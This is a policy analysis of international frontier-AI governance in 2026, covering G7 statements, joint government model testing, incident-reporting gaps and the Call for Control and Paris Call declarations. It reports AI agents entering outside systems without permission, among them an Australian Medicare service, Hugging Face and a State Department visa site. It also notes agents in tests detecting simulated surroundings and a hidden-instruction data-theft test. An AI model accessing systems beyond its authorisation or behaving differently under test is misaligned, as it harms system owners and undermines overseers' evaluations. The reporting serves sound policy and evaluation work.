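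Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter of 30 June, sent 18 days after the first. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The allies' complaints may have helped, but the published letters refer to talks between the company and the US government. Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on standards for releasing such models. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the original security concern.

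The "trusted partner" label stayed in use after the dispute. In CNBC's July report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (republished by ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), two people said the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true if the government only "asks" and companies find it unwise to refuse. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a trusted partner programme that gives companies access to models before their public release, and widespread uncertainty about how the programme works.

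Diplomats discussed the scheme as a way for allies to regain access, but it became an American list of approved companies. No G7 text sets out how a foreign bank or hospital could join it.

The question of which country reviews new models first came up again in September. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, on the grounds that the companies are American.

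### Why Washington wants control, and what the others want

The American security argument is reasonable. Anyone can use a model over the internet from anywhere, and a foreign intelligence service can pose as an ordinary customer. If a flaw in the safeguards lets people use a public model to hack hospitals and power stations, waiting for seven governments to agree could do real harm, while a letter to one company takes effect the same day.

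The United States also competes with China, and its lead in AI brings it money and military power. This gives it reason to be careful about sharing its best models, even with friends. But the competition is also a reason to share them with allies, who could use them to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, as the Australian technology site iTnews pointed out in its account of the trusted partners idea. American companies also need foreign customers, who will pay less for a service that may be cut off suddenly.

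The other G7 members want access to frontier models now and hope to be less dependent later. In mid-June, no European bank had Mythos, although European supervisors were already worried about attackers with similar tools. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that shared access served both Europe and the United States because their financial systems are interconnected. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted Europe to engage with Washington to keep the benefits of AI available to all countries.

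The European Commission is planning large computing centres and has proposed laws to strengthen Europe's own cloud, chip and AI industries. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation fails. Critics say Europe is years behind, according to iTnews. A lag matters a lot in cybersecurity, where attackers may have newer models. But a slightly older European model would be good enough for drafting letters or answering customers, and having one would make a sudden loss of access much less disruptive.

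Developing such a model takes computing power, data, energy and skilled people. On 4 December, the French presidency held a meeting of competition authorities on these inputs, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Access to these inputs has some bearing on safety, since a government that wants independence from a few American companies may still have to rent their data centres.

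The members could have agreed on a modest measure without settling these larger differences. For instance, the United States could promise to give allied governments a day's notice before restricting a model, and to exempt their cybersecurity agencies from the restriction. It would still make the final decision on exports, and the agencies could keep repairing systems while officials argued about access for everyone else.

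### The October statement, step by step

The digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States taking part, and the French presidency then issued its statement on frontier models. 春夏冬 describes the statement in detail, using the Japanese government's provisional translation. Small differences between verbs may have been lost in two translations, but the statement's structure is clear.

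1. **The ministers name two sources of danger.** One is the model itself, through security problems or unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The other is malicious people who use it for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.
2. **They treat the danger as international.** The French presidency recognised that developers build and deploy these models across borders, so both the benefits and the risks are global by nature.
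3. **They discuss measures at every stage.** Developers could identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before anyone releases it. The ministers noted that members' approaches at home were already becoming more alike.
4. **They ask for coordination on information.** Members need a "coordinated" and converging approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents.
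5. **They prefer existing bodies.** Members should draw on the International Network, the OECD, the Hiroshima reporting framework and the organisations that write technical standards. They should work voluntarily with developers and independent experts.
6. **They consider ways to link the G7's four channels.** One option is a dedicated high-level group, which could help when a serious AI development moves quickly and affects several ministries at once.

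The third step is the most useful for safety. Once anyone can download a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so only checks before release can prevent harm. But the ministers only "discussed" measures that developers "could" take. They didn't specify a test, a threshold or a date, and a company that releases a model without testing it for weapons advice would not violate the statement.

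The fourth step would have helped in June. With a working arrangement, American officials could have told their partners about the suspected flaw in Fable 5, and Britain's testers could have said whether they had seen it. But the ministers did not agree on what counts as an incident, who must report it or how quickly, so Washington could still have sent the same letter in the same way a week after the October meeting.

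A high-level group could at least give each government a person to call. Its members would need to be senior enough to speak for several ministries, since an export restriction involves trade and security officials whom a digital minister does not control. The group would also need a rule about when it meets, because one that meets twice a year would have missed the whole 18-day dispute.

By early December, the G7 had not announced a decision to create the group. Some members may have objected, or officials may have had too little time before the presidency changed hands. 春夏冬 notes that Japan has a reason to like the emphasis on existing bodies, because it already runs much of the Hiroshima process, whereas countries would compete to design and lead a new institution.

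### Canada's technology stability board

Canada had suggested such an institution a month earlier. On 22 September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that he had talked with G7 counterparts that day about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon had raised AI safety with other G20 countries a few days before. Prime Minister Carney had said that a global body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

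Carney knows the model well, having chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20 and a few other economies, including China. They agree on standards and review how well members apply them. The board cannot make law, but its members promise to apply its standards at home, where their own supervisors can enforce them.

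Some of this carries over well to AI, where a small number of companies matter most, as in banking. The board publishes a yearly list of about thirty banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and supervisors require those banks to hold more capital. A technology board could likewise list the developers whose models need the closest attention. Both fields also depend on confidential information, and a mistake in either can quickly hurt people in other countries.

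The comparison with the Financial Stability Board is weaker in three ways. Solomon described a job close to approving products before they go on sale, which the Board does not do for banks. The Board also relies on national supervisors with legal powers that took decades to build, while many governments have no official who can order an AI company to delay a release. Finally, large banks have branches in many countries, so several governments have power over each one. The leading AI developers outside China are nearly all American, and other governments influence them mostly by being good customers.

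If such a board existed and found that a new American model was dangerously good at designing toxins, it would inform its members. The EU could restrict the model in Europe under its own law, and Canada could advise Canadians not to use it. But only the United States could readily stop the developer from releasing it at all, and if the US government disagreed with the finding, the release would probably go ahead. The board would still be useful, because the US government would have to explain its decision to allies who had seen the evidence.

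However, the board would first need access to unreleased models, and the White House's position on British testing suggests that this would be hard to get. American officials who want to see a model before a close ally does would be unlikely to let an international body see it first. They might accept a board that received the results of American tests or tested models at the same time as they did.

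The October statement did not adopt Canada's proposal for a new institution. Ministers discussed a much more limited high-level group, which would coordinate officials but do no testing. Canada also renewed its AI security partnership with Britain on 13 October, during Solomon's visit to London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). This route is more practical because two governments that already test models can start work without waiting for five others to agree, but it does not help Italy.

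Whether to include China is the hardest membership question. The Financial Stability Board can represent world finance partly because China is a member. A technology board that grew out of the G7 could share sensitive information among allies but would have no direct influence on Chinese developers. The United States would probably share much less with a board that included China. Solomon's talks with both the G7 and the G20 suggest that Canada had not chosen either version.

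### What the United States may continue in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency after 31 December, along with any unfinished work, and it is the country with the most to lose from outside control of frontier models. In the May declaration, the digital ministers welcomed the American presidency and looked forward to "continued cooperation", but listed no work for it to continue. 春夏冬's account of the October statement mentions no American promise to hold further talks or create the high-level group.

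There is some reason to expect continuity. The United States agreed to the May declaration, including its language on weapons and its praise for the Hiroshima reporting framework, and took part in the October meeting. Its conduct in June also shows that it takes the cyber risk seriously, perhaps more seriously than some of its partners do. Work on cyberattacks and weapons fits an American agenda that treats AI as a matter of national security.

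Agreement on loss of control and shared testing is less certain. Loss of control appears in the October statement, which did not need American consent, but not in the May declaration, which did. A rule on access is less likely still, since the United States would be limiting its own power. As host, it could keep the subject off the agenda without refusing anything. Members that want the high-level group would therefore do better to settle its membership and first meeting while France still chairs the G7.

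## How do governments test models together and share reports of incidents?

In its October 2026 statement on frontier models, the French presidency wanted G7 members to rely on existing bodies to assess models and share information about incidents. The International Network already compares testing methods, and the OECD has designed a common form for incident reports. Neither body can require anything of developers. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, the government didn't know until OpenAI told it three months later.

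### What the International Network does

The American government's testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, founded the Network in November 2024, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that the members took their present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and that Britain became the coordinator. The American and British announcements mention no common budget. In the joint tests, members used their own staff and computers.

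The new name dropped the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already removed from their own names. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate as well as name. In February 2026 Britain's institute described the change more mildly, saying the Network had "re-focused" on the science of evaluation (UK AI Security Institute, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). The Americans said their reasons for taking part included promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence".

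The members' early tests were already about method, so the change was smaller than it looks, but their output has changed more. They published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later one, and the members have written guidance instead. They completed their first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for independent testers and covers choosing a test, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping proper logs. Good guidance can improve many tests that governments never see, but ministers can't learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

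### The three joint tests

| Published | What the members tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on school maths, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| June 2025 | Two chat models' safeguards in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking puzzles | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; for hacking, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office |

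The members ran all three exercises to improve their methods, and said the scores were not the main point. Of the harms the G7 has discussed, only cyberattacks had their own test. None of the exercises covered child abuse material, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

**Agents, July 2025.** Every member except the United States took part in the latest exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. For the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send a real payment. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user wanted something innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were vague or carried a risk the user hadn't noticed,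 such as a request to post a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

Human reviewers passed the larger model on about 46% of tasks and the smaller one on about 23%. The failure rates overstate how often the agents did harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in that kind of technical failure. A government that wants to know how often an agent does harm would need a separate figure for each kind of failure, and Seah and colleagues recommend reporting results by scenario.

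Two other models also marked the agents' work. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient, and disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This matters because people can't mark every test by hand, and institutes will rely on AI judges most for languages that few of their staff speak. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member of the Network.

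Some agents also noticed that their surroundings were simulated. In English, this happened at least twice with one model and five times with the other. One agent made up an identity for an official application while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it thinks its surroundings are simulated, its test score is a poor guide to how it will behave in real use.

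In the hacking part, three institutes gave two open models 119 puzzles from two public collections, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. The settings mattered less than the institutes expected. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped. Making the answers more random lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of puzzle collection had by far the largest effect, so a claim such as "model solves half of hacking tasks" means little without the name of the collection. For the harder collection, the testers used code from the American institute, although the United States did not take part in the exercise.

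An earlier exercise, in 2025, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in several languages, with prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, usually within 10% to 15%. In Cantonese, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. Literal translation weakened the test, because a prompt full of English names may not show how a model treats a real Kiswahili speaker.

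Members did not share the work of the joint exercises evenly. Adan and colleagues reviewed each member's role and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agents, but Singapore ran them. Canada translated, marked answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. It is unclear from the documents whether either country wanted a larger role. Canada is rich, so lack of money can't fully explain the uneven split.

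### Why the same model gets different scores

Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 100 maths problems, and it solves 96 each time. The first institute reports 96%. The second reports 90%, because its limit on answer length cuts off four correct solutions before the final number, and its marking software fails to recognise "1,200" as 1200 in two more.

Much the same thing happened in the 2024 pilot, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore's first score on school maths was 89.9%, well below the others. The teams shared code and logs and traced the differences to length limits and how their software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, against 96.4% for the Americans and 94.8% for the British, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety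 Institutes* (2024).

Governments testing the same model can get different scores even after fixing their mistakes. On the reading test, Britain reported a score of 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The Americans had written more detailed instructions and told the model to reason step by step. All three results are valid, but the British score is closer to what a casual user would get and the American score to what a determined user could get. For dangerous abilities, the higher score is usually more relevant because an attacker will make the effort. If governments had agreed on a limit of 80 for some dangerous skill, a difference like this would put a model over the limit in the American test and under it in the British one.

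The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each puzzle on any one try, an institute that reports the average will publish 30%, while one that gives the model ten tries and counts a puzzle as solved if any of them works will publish about 97%. The agent exercise shows that this is a realistic concern, because each model had mixed results on roughly half the puzzles in the easier collection, solving them on some attempts and failing on others.

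Institutes can prevent most of the confusion by agreeing on the method beforehand and exchanging code and logs afterwards. This is easy for tests of school maths but harder for tests about weapons, because publishing the questions could help malicious people or let developers train their models on them. In a post for the Network, Canada's institute argued for being open about aims and methods while keeping such details private. Two governments that trust each other can share more than aims and methods.

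### Britain, Canada and the American role

The United Kingdom and Canada have worked together on AI safety research since May 2024. Under the partnership they renewed on 13 October 2026, they will hold regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities, new risks and testing methods. They will also work on compatible security standards and improve how they share information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

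Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations are the least certain items, but they would probably help most. In the 2024 pilot, experts from three institutes had to meet every week to work out why their scores differed, and someone who has spent six months in the other country's team would spot such problems sooner. Coordinated evaluations would also give Canada a chance to test models alongside an institute that has often done so. But the announcement doesn't specify a date, the number of staff or which model to test first, so either government could keep its word just by holding meetings.

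In 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum that planned at least one joint test of a public model, according to the US Department of Commerce. Later that year the two countries' institutes went further and tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and gave the company their findings, according to NIST. Testing before release is more useful than testing a public model because the developer can still change the product.

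The American institute's more recent work with partners has mostly been on guidance. It hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed its own draft standards to the Network's. In September 2026 the White House wanted to review American models before Britain did, which is far from testing them together. Britain and Canada can't solve this by working with each other, because the models they most need to see before release are American.

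### The OECD's form for incident reports

Testing finds some problems before release, and incident reports can help governments learn from the rest. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, chose 29 fields for a common form after comparing four existing databases and classification schemes. Seven are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system was involved;
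- who is reporting;
- supporting material;
- severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster";
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the name of the system and the company that made it are optional on the form. This makes sense for a member of the public, who may not know these details, but a developer could leave them out too. An authority that adopts the form can make more fields mandatory.

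The form is voluntary, and the OECD intends it to add to national rules, not replace them. The OECD "encouraged" authorities to test the form but named none that already had. It planned to use the form first in its own AI Incidents Monitor, a public database that gathers cases from news reports. Such a database is useful for spotting trends, but it can include incidents only after journalists report them. The OECD also wanted to let people submit cases directly.

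The form would only partly help in the Medicare case, in which OpenAI's agent gained unauthorised access to a government statistics service during a test run about public spending on medicines. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had reached patients' personal details. The OECD defines an "incident" as an event that has led to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure, and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly have done so. OpenAI might reasonably report the case as a "hazard" and Australian officials as an "incident".

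The form also has no field for when the developer discovered the problem or when it told the victim. A completed report on the Medicare case could therefore omit the three-month gap. Filling in these two dates would take a minute and would let governments compare how quickly companies admit problems.

### Did anyone have to tell Australia sooner?

AI agents from several companies got into outside systems during tests in 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that the public found out through independent research, government testers, and disclosures by AI developers and the companies affected. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the Medicare breach happened in June and OpenAI disclosed it in September. The table compares that delay with the main international arrangements.

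| Arrangement | Did it require earlier notice to Australia? |
|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | No. Developers should share information with governments, but there is no deadline and no named recipient |
| OECD incident form | No. It is voluntary and has no deadline |
| International Network | No. Australia is a member, but developers owe the Network no reports |
| Five Eyes | No. Its channels connect governments, and help only once one of them knows |
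| G7 chair's statement on frontier models | No. It came in October, sets no reporting duty and covers a group Australia doesn't belong to |

The Hiroshima code comes closest to covering this case, since its drafters surely meant information sharing to include telling a government that an AI agent has entered its website. The code does not settle whether the breach or the delay broke Australian law.

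Laws elsewhere were of limited help. OpenAI notified EU authorities about another 2026 case, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but EU rules don't require companies to report incidents to the Australian government. GovAI notes that California officials said the same break-in fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reports. That threshold is probably too high if agents can break into a well-known technology company without triggering a report.

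A reporting deadline might not have saved three months. Such deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so the gain depends on when OpenAI noticed. Governments can also be slow. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and text messages show delays in Canberra over the breach. A company needs to know whom to call, and that person needs to know which agency runs the website.

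On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Accepting that recommendation doesn't create a reporting duty, despite the article's headline. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

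The United States acted in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice form had found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. A new White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Three American agencies also published voluntary advice on handling incidents.

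Under the American plan, a developer whose agent breaks into a foreign ministry would tell the US government, but none of the arrangements in the table obliges the US government to tell the ministry. This gap is the weak point for Australia. The Five Eyes could close it for their own members with a simple promise to pass on, within a day, any report that names a partner's systems. Japan, France, Germany and Italy would need a separate promise.

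Companies have reasons to be wary of strict reporting rules. An early report may be wrong, reveal an unfixed flaw, or end up as evidence in a lawsuit. A very low threshold would also give officials too many trivial cases. Yet the visa applications did no damage and still revealed something important about how an agent behaves when a test goes wrong, so a rule that counts only serious harm would miss the lessons from harmless incidents. At a United Nations meeting in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for international systems for incident reports or notices, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

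Governments could meet most of the objections by splitting the reporting duty in two. A developer would send the affected organisation and its government a short private notice within, say, three days of discovering that an agent had entered a system without permission, regardless of the damage. The full report could follow a month later, once engineers understand the cause and the owner has had time to fix the flaw.

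## Which countries sign wider declarations, and why do others stay out?

Governments that want stricter testing or faster incident reports can write their own declaration and invite others to sign it, without waiting for all seven G7 members to agree. Two groups did this in autumn 2026, and both went further on testing and loss of control than the G7's leaders have. Canada was the only G7 country that had signed both declarations at launch.

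### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Open declarations on AI safety began in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Governments there recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study the risks together and develop policies at home, but set no tests or limits. Computer Weekly lists 28 countries and the EU as signatories, including every G7 member, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

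The most exact promise of the summit series came from companies, at Seoul in May 2024. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen developers agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. A developer might decide, for example, that none of its models may guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If its safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit. OpenAI, Google and Meta signed, as did G42 of the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and a careless one can set them high, but the commitment does specify a condition under which a developer would stop.

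At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, including the whole G7, signed a general declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. They also issued a statement of intent on safety science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes built on that statement when it started in November 2024, according to *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks.

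France hosted the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and moved the emphasis to access, jobs and energy use. The signatories praised the earlier summits and "noted" the companies' commitments, but added no promise of their own on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. CNW (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and India signed, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

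More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It deals mainly with spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary projects. It also expresses a general wish for secure and trustworthy AI but sets no tests, limits or deadlines.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while severe risks went from the main subject to a minor one. This is partly because two later hosts, France and India, wanted to talk about investment and access. Vague wording also makes it easier for the United States and China to sign the same declaration.

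### The Call for Control

The leaders of Norway and Finland took the opposite approach in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published on 21 September 2026. They and the other signatories referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The version from the President of the Republic of Finland contains three requests:

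1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

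AFP reported in The Jakarta Post that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures" (*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). The word "mandatory" supports that reading, but it appears in a request about companies' own protocols, which a developer could satisfy by making tests compulsory for its own staff. None of the leaders promised to introduce a law, although several run governments that could draft one.

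The third request is the most ambitious. Suppose states set the threshold at a model that can break into a power company's network without human help. If a developer found that its new model could do this, the institution would call governments together, ideally before the release. This would require an agreed threshold, a reliable way to measure it, and a rule that somebody must report the result, and states have none of these yet. Measurement alone would take a lot of work, since three friendly government institutes got different scores from the same model on a reading test. Canada's proposed technology stability board could do some of the institution's job.

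Sources differ on how many countries signed the text. The first list has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have signed overnight, since the text was still open for signature, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice.

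### The Paris Call

President Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company bosses and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI safety and security is unusual because governments and companies signed the same document. Some of its promises apply to all signatories and others only to "policy makers" or "developers of frontier models". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text.

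The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include testing protocols and stress test results.

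The repository is one of the best ideas in the text because anyone will be able to check in a year whether it exists and what it contains. However, the signatories did not say who would run it, who would pay or when it would open. They also decide for themselves which findings are sensitive. They have good reason to keep details of weapons tests private, but a developer could use the same exception to hide an embarrassing score.

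All the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. This promise is only as strong as each country's standards, and where the authorities have set none, developers have nothing to comply with. On compensation, policy makers only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

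The developers' own promises vary a lot in strength. Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks are known, and to having mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". That wording matters because several of the 2026 break-ins happened while developers were testing their models. The shutdown commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

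The developers say they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never allowed outside evaluation could argue that refusing it is consistent with its existing practices. The developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open models, for instance through abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A stronger promise would have been awkward for signatories such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish models for anyone to download.

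**Incidents and whistleblowers.** The third commitment is to share information, report incidents and build early warning systems, but the detailed wording is much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The Paris Call sets no deadline for warning the owner of a system that an AI agent has entered, so a developer could sign it and still wait three months to tell a foreign government about a breach.

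The clearest commitment by governments is to offer employees and others secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. A journalist could check this by asking each signatory government how to contact its channel.

At least one word in the text changed around the launch. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that urgently need results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification", as does the Dutch copy. The addition suggests that the drafters were still working on the text at the last minute, but it doesn't commit anyone to inspections.

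Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. She also points out that it contains no shared risk limits. This is a serious gap, because two and a half years after companies promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds, governments could reasonably have proposed a common one for at least the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

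### Which G7 members signed?

The table shows the signatures of G7 members and the EU on the two 2026 texts at launch and on three earlier declarations.

| Member | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
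| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not at launch; later accounts conflict |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not at launch; on a later Dutch list |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Commission's president | No |

Only Canada signed all five. The United States is the only member that clearly stayed out of the last three.

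Sources differ on whether Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call. The Canadian list and Stanciuc's report from the evening of 10 November each name six governments. The Dutch government's list, published that morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. But a day later, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed.

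The Canadian page says the declaration is open to new endorsements, so late signatures would explain some of the difference. The Dutch list includes Japan but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list, so somebody may have confused the company with the country. *PM call with President Macron of France* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes Andy Burnham's part in the meeting without mentioning a signature, but the office published it more than two hours before the French presidency posted the declaration, so the omission proves little. A single official list with signature dates would have avoided the confusion.

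### Why do some stay out?

The United States has explained its general view of such declarations more fully than why it did not sign any particular one. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House criticised international bodies for promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and said Chinese companies had tried to shape standards on facial recognition and surveillance. Two months later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

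The argument about China is partly convincing. China signed neither 2026 text, so American developers might have to wait for tests when Chinese developers don't. How much this matters depends on how long the wait is. If an American company had a six-month lead, a two-week test would use up less than a tenth of it. The leading American companies already test their models before release, so the extra delay might be shorter still.

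The argument against regulation also fits poorly with what Washington did in June, when it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models at short notice. An American official can accept strict control of a dangerous model and still object to foreigners having a say in it. This would explain why the United States could sign the New Delhi text, which left every decision to national governments, but not the Call for Control, whose signatories want UN members to consider a new institution. It would not fully explain why the United States stayed out of the Paris Call, since that text relies on national authorities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, so the Americans were at least willing to talk.

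Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: evaluating risks, sharing alerts and making developers responsible. The list of signatories doesn't support such a broad claim, because about 50 people took part and the list had only 20 names at launch.

**The United Kingdom.** Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement for almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson told The Guardian that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Some commentators suspected that Britain was following the United States, which the government denied. The stated objection was fair, since the statement added almost nothing on severe risks.

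This doesn't explain Britain's absence from the Call for Control, which is entirely about severe risks. Burnham had said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. He may not have wanted to limit his options by endorsing someone else's plan, but that is a guess.

**Japan and Italy.** Takaichi asked for closer international cooperation at the Paris meeting (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). If she then declined to sign, she does not appear to have explained why. Japan may prefer to build on the Hiroshima process, which it has put a lot of work into, though the Paris Call doesn't really compete with that process, since its signatories credit it as part of their groundwork. Italy has apparently given no public reason for not signing either 2026 text.

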